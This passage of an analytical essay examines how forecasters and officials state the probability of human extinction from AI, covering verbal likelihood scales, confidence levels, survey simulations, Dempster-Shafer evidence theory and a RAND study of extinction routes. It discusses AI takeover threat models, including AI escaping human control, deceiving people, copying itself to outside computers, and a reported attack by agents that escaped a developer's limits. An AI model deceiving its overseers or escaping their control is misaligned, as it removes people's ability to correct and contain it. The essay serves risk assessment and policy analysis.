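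In *The problem with P(doom)*, economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) describes how the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock dealt with vague predictions by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting won't work for extinction. But a precise definition still lets people compare two estimates and helps them decide which earlier, smaller events are relevant. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses of money or life, which people can observe.

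### Three factors with different support

The researcher can also explain how they arrived at 10 percent. Suppose they multiplied three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

| Factor | Probability | US term | Confidence | Main reason for the confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AI far more capable than any human in time for the other steps to happen by the deadline | 0.5 | roughly even chance | moderate | Much data on AI progress, though forecasters have often underestimated it |
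| People fail to control it | 0.4 | unlikely | low | Researchers can test only present systems, which may behave differently |
| It kills everyone by the deadline | 0.5 | roughly even chance | low | Almost no relevant observations |

The confidence levels were chosen for this example, and someone who trusts tests of current systems could reasonably choose "moderate" for the second factor. Either way, a single label for the whole estimate would hide that the first factor has better support than the third.

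The overall confidence level is not an average of the three, and it can be higher than the lowest. Suppose another forecaster has very good evidence that the chance of anyone building such a system in time is only 1 percent. The chance of extinction by this route then cannot exceed 1 percent, so the forecaster could have high confidence that the risk is small even while knowing nothing about the other two factors. The researcher in the example puts the first factor at 50 percent, so doubts about control and lethality matter far more. Knowing nothing about those two would mean the risk could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent.

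The factors also show which news should change the estimate. Another person might reach the same p(doom) of 10 percent with 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, because they think someone is more likely to build superintelligence but are more optimistic about controlling it. If someone then built it with enough time left before the deadline, the first researcher's estimate would double to 20 percent, while the second person's would rise only to 12.5 percent.

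Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about what form that power would take. Even a perfect forecast of the total would not have prepared them for laptops. Similarly, a government that hears only "10 percent" cannot tell whether the researcher is more worried about how soon superintelligence will arrive or about whether anyone could control it.

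However, multiplying the three factors gives a single estimate only if they are stated as numbers. If an analyst reported just the US terms, a reader who multiplied the ends of their ranges would get anything from about 4 percent ("almost no chance") to 14 percent ("very unlikely"). The three factors also cover only one route to extinction, so someone who uses a broader definition has to add the other routes.

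### Writing the judgment

A 10 percent chance is "very unlikely" on the US scale and "highly unlikely" on the British one. The US directive requires one of its terms but doesn't mention adding a percentage. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which printed percentages in its reports in the 1970s, told analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone" using them to express likelihood, according to *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). For extinction, though, the number is worth printing beside the term because the terms are so broad.

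The confidence level goes in a separate sentence, followed immediately by the reasons for it. "Low" fits this example because two of the three factors have little support and well-informed people disagree widely.

ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and to explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. One such assumption in this example is that the problems people have in controlling present AI systems will also affect far more capable ones. If that is wrong, the chance of losing control might be 10 percent instead of 40, and the overall estimate would fall to 2.5 percent.

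An assumption must not accidentally make the estimate conditional. If the researcher wrote "we assume that no government intervenes", the 10 percent would apply only to a world without intervention. The probability itself should account for uncertain events such as a treaty. A forecaster who had properly averaged over every hypothesis would have no assumptions left to list. Nobody manages this for extinction, so naming the beliefs that most affect the result is still useful.

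Finally, the analyst names in advance the indicators that would change the judgment. In October 2026, Hinton told the Guardian that the idea of rogue AI agents communicating among themselves had struck people as science fiction a few years earlier, and said "it's all happened" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). The Guardian connected his remarks to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. Hinton may well be right that such events are warnings. But without an earlier statement of how they would affect his estimate, nobody can tell whether they should have raised it or whether his 10 percent already allowed for them.

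The finished version might read as follows.

> **This reference's own illustration, not a published assessment**
>
> AI systems outside human control are very unlikely (about a 10 percent chance) to cause the death of every human by 31 December 2036. This overall estimate allows for steps that companies and governments may take to prevent it. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has observed AI far more capable than humans, and results from testing present systems may not apply to it. Well-informed people who have heard one another's arguments still give estimates of the risk this century that differ more than a hundredfold. Our first main assumption is that the problems people have in controlling present AI systems will also affect far more capable ones. If they do not, our estimate would fall to about 2.5 percent. Our second is that a far more capable system outside human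 control would have about an even chance of killing everyone by the deadline. If that chance were only 5 percent, our estimate would fall to about 1 percent. We would raise our estimate if AI systems took over most of the research needed to build their successors, or if they repeatedly copied themselves to outside computers despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. We would lower it if a method of control kept working as AI systems became much more capable, if AI in 2030 were still only a capable assistant, or if the leading governments enforced a limit on building far more capable systems.

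The rewriting adds no evidence, and a critic could object that it is a lot of detail based on three guesses. But it gives the critic specific claims to dispute. Someone who thinks the estimate is absurd now has to decide whether that is because nobody will build such a system by 2036, because people will control it, or because it would leave survivors.

### Does "very unlikely" sound too reassuring?

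Hinton told the Guardian that anyone who heard there was a 10 percent chance of a bus crashing wouldn't get on. He was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent "not grounded on science". The comparison assumes the 10 percent figure, so it doesn't answer Huang's objection. But it does show the problem with "very unlikely", the correct term for a 10 percent chance on the US scale. Most people would probably board if the driver told them a crash was "very unlikely".

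Readers may take "very unlikely" to mean roughly the right number. Friedman and colleagues cite an analysis by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz in which people usually interpreted the phrase as 8 percent, which is close enough to 10. But in everyday speech people use it for things they don't intend to do anything about, and the scale applies it to both a 10 percent chance of a cabinet reshuffle and a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. Stating the percentage and the outcome in the same sentence, as the illustration does, should reduce the problem.

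"Unlikely", the next term up the scale, may mislead readers. Its official US range is 20 to 45 percent, but it corresponded to 16 percent in Mosteller and Youtz's analysis. If a report called a 40 percent chance of extinction "unlikely", a reader who hadn't seen the scale could think the chance was less than half that.

### More than 10 percent, less than 1 percent

Hubinger's ">10%" is harder to rewrite than a plain 10 percent. Taken literally, it fits six of the seven US terms, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", and excludes only "almost no chance". "At least very unlikely" would confuse readers, so an analyst would have to write something like "more than a remote chance". People who believe 60 percent don't usually say "more than 10" in conversation, so Hubinger's own estimate was probably not that high. But an official reader shouldn't have to guess, and asking Hubinger for a central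 estimate would have settled it.

Reporters can also turn an estimate into a lower bound. The News International wrote that Hinton had endorsed an "over" 10 percent probability, but it quotes him calling "a 10% chance" not unreasonable. The interviewer had asked about more than 10 percent, and the article attributed that wording to Hinton.

Many forecasters put the risk below 1 percent, where the US scale has no term. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and an analyst who rounded it up to 1 percent to fit the scale would more than double it.

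The British scale has a term for such small risks, but very different estimates can fall under neighbouring terms. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, which is a "remote chance" on this scale. The concerned group's estimate of 20 percent was about 167 times as high, but it is only one term up, at "highly unlikely". Estimates of 40 percent and 80 percent differ only by a factor of two but are two terms apart, as "realistic possibility" and "highly likely".

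The official terms divide the scale mostly by percentage points, which makes sense if readers mainly want to know whether something will happen. For a disaster, the ratio between two probabilities often matters more, because a risk 100 times as large means 100 times as many expected deaths. A scale for extinction risk would need several more terms below 5 percent, or analysts could give the number instead.

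### Low confidence in which sentence?

Two analysts who both believe the chance is 10 percent, with equally poor evidence, could write:

- "Extinction from AI by 2036 is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment."
- "Extinction from AI by 2036 is possible. We have low confidence in this judgment."

Both versions rest on the same evidence, but low confidence weakens a reassurance in the first and a warning in the second. A reader of the first may therefore conclude that the danger is greater than the analyst admits, while a reader of the second may conclude that the analyst is worrying about nothing. The second version is also badly worded, because "possible" covers any chance above zero, so low confidence in it would mean doubt about whether extinction can happen at all. Analysts who use "possible" in Kent's sense should explain why they give no odds instead of adding a confidence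 level.

A third analyst might write that humanity is "very likely" to survive AI through 2036, because the chance of survival is 90 percent. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn that people react more negatively to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving, and suggest that authors consider reporting both probabilities.

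Reporting the chances of both extinction and survival would still leave out the chance that humans survive but lose control of AI. In the three-factor example, the chance that AI escapes human control is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, and half of that ends in extinction by the deadline. The other half, 10 percent, is included in the 90 percent chance of survival. An analyst who writes that humans are "very likely to survive" should therefore also state the 10 percent chance that they survive without control.

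If the doubts make the estimate more likely to be too low than too high, or the reverse, the analyst should also say so. Otherwise, most readers will assume whichever direction fits what they already believed. "Low confidence, mainly because we may be underestimating how soon such systems will arrive" suggests that the risk may be higher than estimated, while "low confidence, mainly because we may be overestimating how dangerous they would be" suggests that it may be lower.

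### Experiments on words and numbers

Some critics of p(doom) share the British analysts' worry that numbers look too precise. Friedman and colleagues tested a version of this worry in August 2015. They reasoned that if numbers create an illusion of rigour, officials who receive them should be more willing to approve risky actions and less willing to wait for more information.

The participants were 407 national security officials in two military education programmes, 208 in the first and 199 in the second, and 1,458 members of the public recruited online. They read fictional proposals, such as a raid to free hostages from a compound in Syria. The first group of officials and the public read three kinds of proposal, and the second group of officials read only the hostage raid. Participants were randomly assigned to read the analysts' estimates in words or as percentages. They then rated their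 support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

The results went against the illusion-of-rigour argument, since none of the groups became consistently more willing to take risks when they saw numbers. Among the public, numbers lowered support for acting by an average of 0.45 points. In the first group of officials, overall support for acting was almost the same with words and with numbers. In the second group, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

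The reason for this caution is less clear, and Friedman and colleagues leave it to later research. The words and numbers may have meant different things to readers. In one version of the hostage proposal, some readers were told that harm to nearby civilians was "unlikely" and others that the risk was 35 percent. If people read "unlikely" as about 16 percent, as in Mosteller and Youtz's analysis, those who saw words were considering a much safer raid. It would also have looked more likely to succeed. The numbers gave a 65 percent chance that the hostages were there and an 80 percent chance of rescuing them if so, or 52 percent overall. The words were "likely" and "very likely," which people usually read as 69 and 85 percent, or about 59 percent overall.

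If this explains much of the effect, numbers made people more cautious by correcting the overly optimistic impression that the words gave. The same correction would be small for a 10 percent estimate, because "very unlikely" already suggests roughly 10 percent.

The experiment also tested numbers only alongside a warning. Both versions of the hostage proposal told readers that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. The result is therefore encouraging for a statement like the illustration above, which gives the number and then explains its weaknesses, but it provides little evidence about a headline that contains only "10 percent".

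The cautious choice is also unclear for AI. In the experiment, the risky action was a raid or a strike, and the cautious choice was to wait. With AI, one official may want to delay building superintelligence because it seems risky, while another may want to delay strict regulation for the same reason.

The second experiment gives more support to those who distrust numbers. Friedman and colleagues asked the first group of officials and another 1,561 members of the public to judge how likely statements about world affairs were to be true, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. Officials who used percentages scored about 14 percent worse on accuracy, mostly because they gave more extreme answers. The gap shrank to between 6 and 8 percent when the researchers assigned more realistic values to the words, and the more accurate half of the participants showed no significant difference.

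When an interviewer asks for a p(doom), the answer may be more precise than the evidence supports. A forecaster who has to choose a number can say 0.001 percent without any evidence to distinguish it from 0.1 percent, while one who has to choose a verbal term can go no lower than "almost no chance". Verbal terms prevent this false precision, but they also hide real differences between small risks. They seem a better choice for talk show guests than for superforecasters and others who have practised with small probabilities, for whom they seem a bad one.

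In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about how people understand probability terms. Readers understood these scales better than those then used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence. The UK government now says that academic research informed its scale, and that the terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. This match may not hold for extinction, since readers may interpret "highly unlikely" differently when the outcome is the death of everyone they know.

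### Would the climate panel print the number?

Climate scientists have combined likelihood and confidence for many years, and they have a stricter rule than the intelligence services about when to state a likelihood. SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* explains that the IPCC bases confidence in a finding on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree. The IPCC's likelihood terms have numerical ranges. Under the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, authors should give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. They then don't need to state the confidence level, because the likelihood term implies it. When confidence is lower, authors can give a confidence level alone, or just describe the evidence and the agreement.

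By this standard, the 10 percent estimate would probably be left out. An IPCC author who accepted the illustration's reasons for low confidence would write something like "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood. The three factors would also be given no likelihoods, because even the best supported has only moderate confidence. The sceptics' 0.12 percent would be left out too, because it rests on no firmer evidence than the higher estimates.

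A careful survey of experts might offer a way around the rule, because the guidance accepts expert judgment as a basis for a probability and doesn't require a frequency or a computer simulation. But the surveys of extinction risk disagree so much that it is hard to see how they could support high confidence. An estimate of the risk over a very short period would have a better chance of reaching it, and the IPCC has a term for such cases, "exceptionally unlikely", which covers zero to 1 percent.

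The panel adopted its guidance partly because its authors had been inconsistent. According to IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), in the previous assessment the working group on the physical science mostly used likelihood, while the group on the effects of climate change used a mixture of likelihood and confidence. The confusion continued under the new guidance. *Confident, likely, or both?*, which examines three later special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that a bare "high confidence" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that".

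Authors have also given likelihoods without the usual high confidence. The panel's 2013 report on the physical science said, with medium confidence, that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere in 1,400 years. Presumably they thought readers would prefer a likelihood with a warning to none at all.

Under the IPCC's rule, nobody could mistake a guess about extinction for a well-supported estimate, but an official who read "limited evidence, low agreement" would not know whether the estimated chance was one in a thousand or one in three. The intelligence format gives the official that information, and it works well as long as the likelihood and the confidence level stay together. After the CIA's announcement about COVID-19, some news outlets dropped the confidence level almost at once. If the same would happen to an official estimate of extinction, there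 is a good case for using the IPCC's rule in public documents and the intelligence format in briefings for people who will read both statements.

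## Ranges, Belief and Plausibility as alternatives to a single number

News outlets can leave out a confidence level when it is stated separately from the estimate. Forecasters can make this harder by expressing their uncertainty in the estimate itself, either as a range of probabilities or as separate numbers for the evidence for and against extinction. They could also decline to estimate the probability and say only whether extinction is possible.

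### A range of risks

Someone who answers "between 1 and 30 percent" expresses more doubt than someone who answers "10 percent", but doesn't say whether 30 percent is as likely as 1 percent. A distribution shows this by giving each possible level of risk a weight.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, estimates the chance that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, which need not kill everyone. The estimate has no deadline and assumes that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. For the estimate, Bates surveyed 42 people from the community that worries about AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey asked about six steps to disaster, adapted from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One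 step was that a misbehaving system grows powerful enough to overcome humanity.

Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, in each of which he drew one answer at random for each question and multiplied the six. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the simulations and 50 percent or more in about 5 percent of them. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6 percent.

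Low answers matter more than high ones here because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. A step with a 10 percent chance cuts the running total to a tenth, and no later step can raise it again, since even a certain step leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose disaster needs only two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance.

| | Second step 10% | Second step 90% |
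|---|---|---|
| First step 10% | 1% | 9% |
| First step 90% | 9% | 81% |

Three of the four worlds have a risk below 10 percent, but the ordinary average of the four is 25 percent. Ignoring the spread and multiplying the average answers, 0.5 × 0.5, gives the same figure. The two figures always match when the steps vary independently, so the spread can't lower the ordinary average.

The 1.6 percent is so low because it is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, Bates turned each world's risk into odds, averaged them by multiplying and taking a root, and converted the result back into a probability. In the two-step example, this gives about 12.5 percent instead of 25. The ordinary average of Bates's simulated worlds is just under 10 percent. (The 18.7 percent is higher still because Bates also used the geometric mean to average the survey answers, most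 of which were high.)

Anyone who has to make a single decision, and can't find out beforehand which world they are in, should use the ordinary average, for the same reason that a forecaster should average over hypotheses. In the two-step example, a ticket that pays $100 if disaster happens is worth $25. Someone who trusted the geometric mean and sold it for $12.50 would lose $12.50 on average. If 5 percent of worlds have a risk of at least 50 percent, as in Bates's results, those worlds alone bring the ordinary average to at least 2.5 percent, which is already more than 1.6 percent.

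Bates accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds, and cares more about the shape of the distribution. When the simulated results represent worlds we might be living in, the ordinary average seems clearly right for a bet, although there are decent arguments for using the geometric mean to pool several people's forecasts of one event.

Bates's slogan, "means are misleading", is more convincing when people can learn more before they act. In a discussion of the essay, Bates gave the example of a house with a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. The owner then hears that one local electrician did terrible work. If that electrician wired the house, the risk is 50 percent a year, and if not, it is 1 percent. An insurer who had to set a price without knowing who did the wiring would need only the average. The owner should find out who did it, because the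 right response is either to replace the wiring or to do little, and a precaution suited to a 10 percent risk fits neither case.

For the same reason, Bates wants funders to spend more on discovering whether the risk from AI is high or low. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* is less clear about which question would reveal this. According to its summary, it is whether AI turns out to be easy to align, but its results suggest that it is whether people could contain a misaligned system. The self-described experts were also much more pessimistic about containment, giving on average a 76 percent chance that such a system would overcome humanity, compared with 57 percent for the whole group.

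The simulations are doubtful evidence for Bates's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world. The spread comes from disagreement among 42 people, some of whom may be wrong, and picking their answers at random may not describe how the world might be. The method also combines one person's optimism about the first step with another's pessimism about the second. If the steps in the small example were linked, so that both were at 10 percent or both at 90, the only possible risks would be 1 and 81 percent, and the average would rise to 41 percent.

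As Bates acknowledges, the result also depends on treating disaster rather than survival as the outcome that needs several steps. If the table showed the chance of survival instead, three of the four worlds would have a risk above 90 percent, and the same method could lead to the conclusion that we probably live in a high-risk world.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Someone who gives a distribution must still assign a weight to every level of risk, which is hard to do with very little knowledge. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) objects that people rarely have grounds for the shape of the distribution they choose. He thinks that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) and only a little aleatory (due to chance). He recommends evidence theory, also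 known as Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an analyst leave some of the weight unassigned.

An analyst who knows that a coin is fair gives half the weight to heads and half to tails. An analyst who knows nothing about the coin gives all the weight to "heads or tails" and none to either side alone, as *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2026) explains. A forecaster who had to give one probability of heads would probably say 50 percent in both cases.

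Lohn's own example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. He asks three questions about the next roll:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One side in six certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6, or about 17 percent. This is the *Belief* in a star.
- How much remains after subtracting the evidence against a star? Two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6, or about 67 percent. This is the *Plausibility* of a star.
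- How probable is a star? One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3, or about 33 percent.

The difference between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. If you had seen all six, both would equal the ordinary probability.

For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. C is the Belief in catastrophe, and 1 − N is its Plausibility. The die's triplet, with a star in place of catastrophe, is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn uses

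p = C / (C + N),

which leaves ignorance out. For the die, this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3, as it should.

He applies this to the 25 percent that the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration first gave for an existential catastrophe by 2100. (Lohn calls the event extinction, but the question also counted a collapse of civilisation.) Both of these triplets have a probability of 25 percent:

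| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and has three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it. An expert with the second has evidence in the same ratio but very little of it, and so can rule out almost nothing. The researcher and the dinner guest who both say "10 percent" could differ in the same way. The researcher's triplet might be [0.05, 0.45, 0.5] and the guest's [0.001, 0.009, 0.99].

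Lohn also shows that two groups could have equal Belief in catastrophe but very different probabilities. The sceptics in the collaboration began at 0.1 percent, which fits [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], while the concerned group's 25 percent fits [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. If those were their real views, they would disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this was their only disagreement, because the concerned group thought the history of less intelligent species supported its view. But nobody asked either group for the extra numbers, so their answers don't show whether Lohn is right.

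### Does the conversion work?

Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would split in the same proportions as the existing evidence. This is reasonable for the die if you saw three sides at random, but much harder to defend for AI, because evidence from present systems is not a random sample of the evidence about far more capable ones.

In a footnote, Lohn says that ignorance effectively acts as a uniform prior of 0.5, meaning a starting assumption that catastrophe and no catastrophe are equally likely. That doesn't match his formula. If an analyst splits the ignorance in the second triplet equally, the probability is

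0.001 + 0.996/2 = 0.499,

or about 50 percent instead of 25. Even for the die, an equal split gives 5/12, or about 42 percent, instead of 33. The two methods agree only when there is no ignorance or when the evidence on each side is equal. So the example that shows how one probability can hide two different states of knowledge depends on a disputable choice about what to do with ignorance.

The formula is also extremely sensitive to small changes in its inputs when ignorance is high. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a probability of 25 percent, which rises to 50 percent if N is 0.001 and falls to 10 percent if N is 0.009. No expert could reliably tell these triplets apart. Readers can still learn from this sensitivity that a little new evidence could move the estimate a long way.

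Lohn's formula works worst for an expert with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25 percent" may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], because they are reporting Belief and calling it probability. The formula turns this into 0.25/0.25, or 100 percent. With no evidence either way, it gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Lohn could reply that nobody should convert these triplets, because such experts aren't stating a probability. An official choosing between policies may still need a probability, and would then have to get it some other way.

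### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining several people's views. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in catastrophe. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 are all ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The analyst multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's. Both experts support catastrophe in 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 of the total. A supports it while B is ignorant in 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and B supports it while A is ignorant in 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. The combined Belief is therefore 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. The experts have no evidence against catastrophe, so its Plausibility is 1.

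If the experts assign all of the remainder to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement is then 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 on no catastrophe. The other 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 but Plausibility rises to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

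In a middle case, Lohn's analyst treats each expert as only 30 percent reliable. Expert A's [0.15, 0.85, 0] becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7], and Expert B's becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
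| A mixture (30% reliability) | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| A mixture (30% reliability) | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The combined Belief varies by more than a factor of ten, even though the experts' numbers stay the same. Most of the difference comes from how the analyst interprets the remainder. The choice of rule affects Belief much less. The analyst would have to ask the experts what they meant, because that isn't clear from "15 percent" alone.

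Combining estimates from more experts makes the problem worse. If ten people all say "15 percent" and the other 85 percent represents ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. If the 85 percent instead represents belief that there will be no catastrophe, the same rule gives about 3 in 100 million.

The 4.2 percent is strange because it is lower than either expert's figure. Lohn explains that both experts are providing independent evidence against catastrophe, and he notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same number. That holds if both experts started at 50 percent before seeing their evidence. If they started at 1 percent, then 15 and 20 percent would mean that each had found strong evidence *for* catastrophe, and combining that independent evidence would give about 81 percent. The result therefore also depends on what the experts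 believed before seeing their evidence, which the triplet doesn't record.

AI experts rarely have independent evidence, because they mostly read the same research and test similar models. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. For the two partly reliable experts, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], with a Belief between theirs. This seems the better choice for most surveys of AI risk, so the two rules designed to handle conflict would seldom apply to the field's best-known disagreement.

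### Pearl's criticism and Lohn's limits

For a single die, Belief and Plausibility can be read as the lowest and highest defensible probabilities. Lohn warns that this reading can fail, particularly after someone combines conflicting sources. He cites the 1990 paper *Reasoning With Belief Functions* by Judea Pearl, who has often criticised Belief and Plausibility. For the two experts, Dempster's rule gives 4.2 percent for both measures, and treating that as a range would exclude what each expert said.

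Pearl's coin argument also implies that anyone with a good model of what could cause a catastrophe would not need Belief and Plausibility. Lohn's best answer is probably that nobody has such a model for AI. He also quotes Pearl's concession that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", though describing evidence is a more modest use than calculating with it.

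Lohn acknowledges several limits. No rule for combining evidence is always best, some lead to paradoxical results, and he calls the variety of outcomes "an important shortcoming". Experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying to quantify something nobody knows. Their answers could be less accurate than probabilities, which forecasters have had more practice giving. They could also be more accurate, if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claims. Engineers who use evidence theory to locate damage in a structure, as in *On an optimization framework for damage localization in structures* (2025), can check their results by inspecting the structure, but nobody can check a triplet for extinction that way.

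He also expects that high Plausibility numbers might motivate more aggressive policy. Using them this way is risky, because a Plausibility of 99 percent in a headline would make extinction look nearly certain, when the number mostly reflects a lack of evidence against it. For the same reason, Plausibility would also be close to 100 percent for many wonderful outcomes that nobody has studied.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert could answer both questions in words, without a formula or a combination rule. Asking about each side separately would also help with p(doom), because people who give a low number often haven't said whether they have evidence of safety or have just seen no good evidence of danger.

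### Asking only whether extinction is possible

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, tested a hypothesis instead of using probabilities. The hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", so one convincing scenario would disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team doubted whether estimates of extinction risk help policymakers.

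The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to rebuild the population. They looked at three methods.

The report found nuclear weapons to be the least threatening. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

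Engineered pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but that isolated communities would cut themselves off and AI would have to find them to cause extinction. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

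The third method was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would be enough to leave nowhere habitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental. The hypothesis was about AI, and the researchers did not establish that AI would make this way of killing everyone any easier.

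They also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers died. They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

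The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods human researchers had thought of. It also thought the study's standard was too strict, because a conqueror doesn't have to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

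This is a good objection to the study's scope. Failing to find a route is weak evidence that none exists, and the three scenarios leave out slow extinction after a takeover. But a reader replied below the post that the Observatory should have offered a concrete strategy. The surrender of the Netherlands shows that it can take little force to make people give up control, but extinction would take further steps, and the Observatory gives little reason to think an AI in control would take them.

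*'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, October 2026) reported on a Lancet study that named both dangers as extinction threats this century but called the likelihood of both low. RAND's team had found that even the world's entire nuclear arsenal would probably leave survivors. The two studies disagree about what is possible, but someone could accept either and still give the same small probability of extinction.

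A policymaker can learn little about the size of the risk from a finding that extinction is possible. "We cannot rule out the possibility" is compatible with one chance in a million and with one in two. In Lohn's terms, it means only that Plausibility is above zero. Like Kent's "possible", it gives no odds, but RAND's team did explain what would have to happen for AI to cause extinction.

That explanation is useful in itself, because officials can use the four requirements to decide which developments to watch, such as AI systems that can run and repair their own infrastructure. The scenarios also suggest where defences would help. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, limits on greenhouse gases and research on AI safety, all of which have benefits even if AI never threatens anyone. He also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons to lower extinction risk, which is odd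 after finding that they probably couldn't cause extinction. The best reason for it may be the report's warning that methods could be combined, with nuclear strikes on the survivors of a pandemic.

Vermeer goes further than his method allows when he rejects shutting AI down. He argues that people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He may be right, but whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on how large the risk is. Nearly everyone would agree with him if it were one in a million, but few would if it were one in two. An argument for a shutdown based on the same study would have the same problem.

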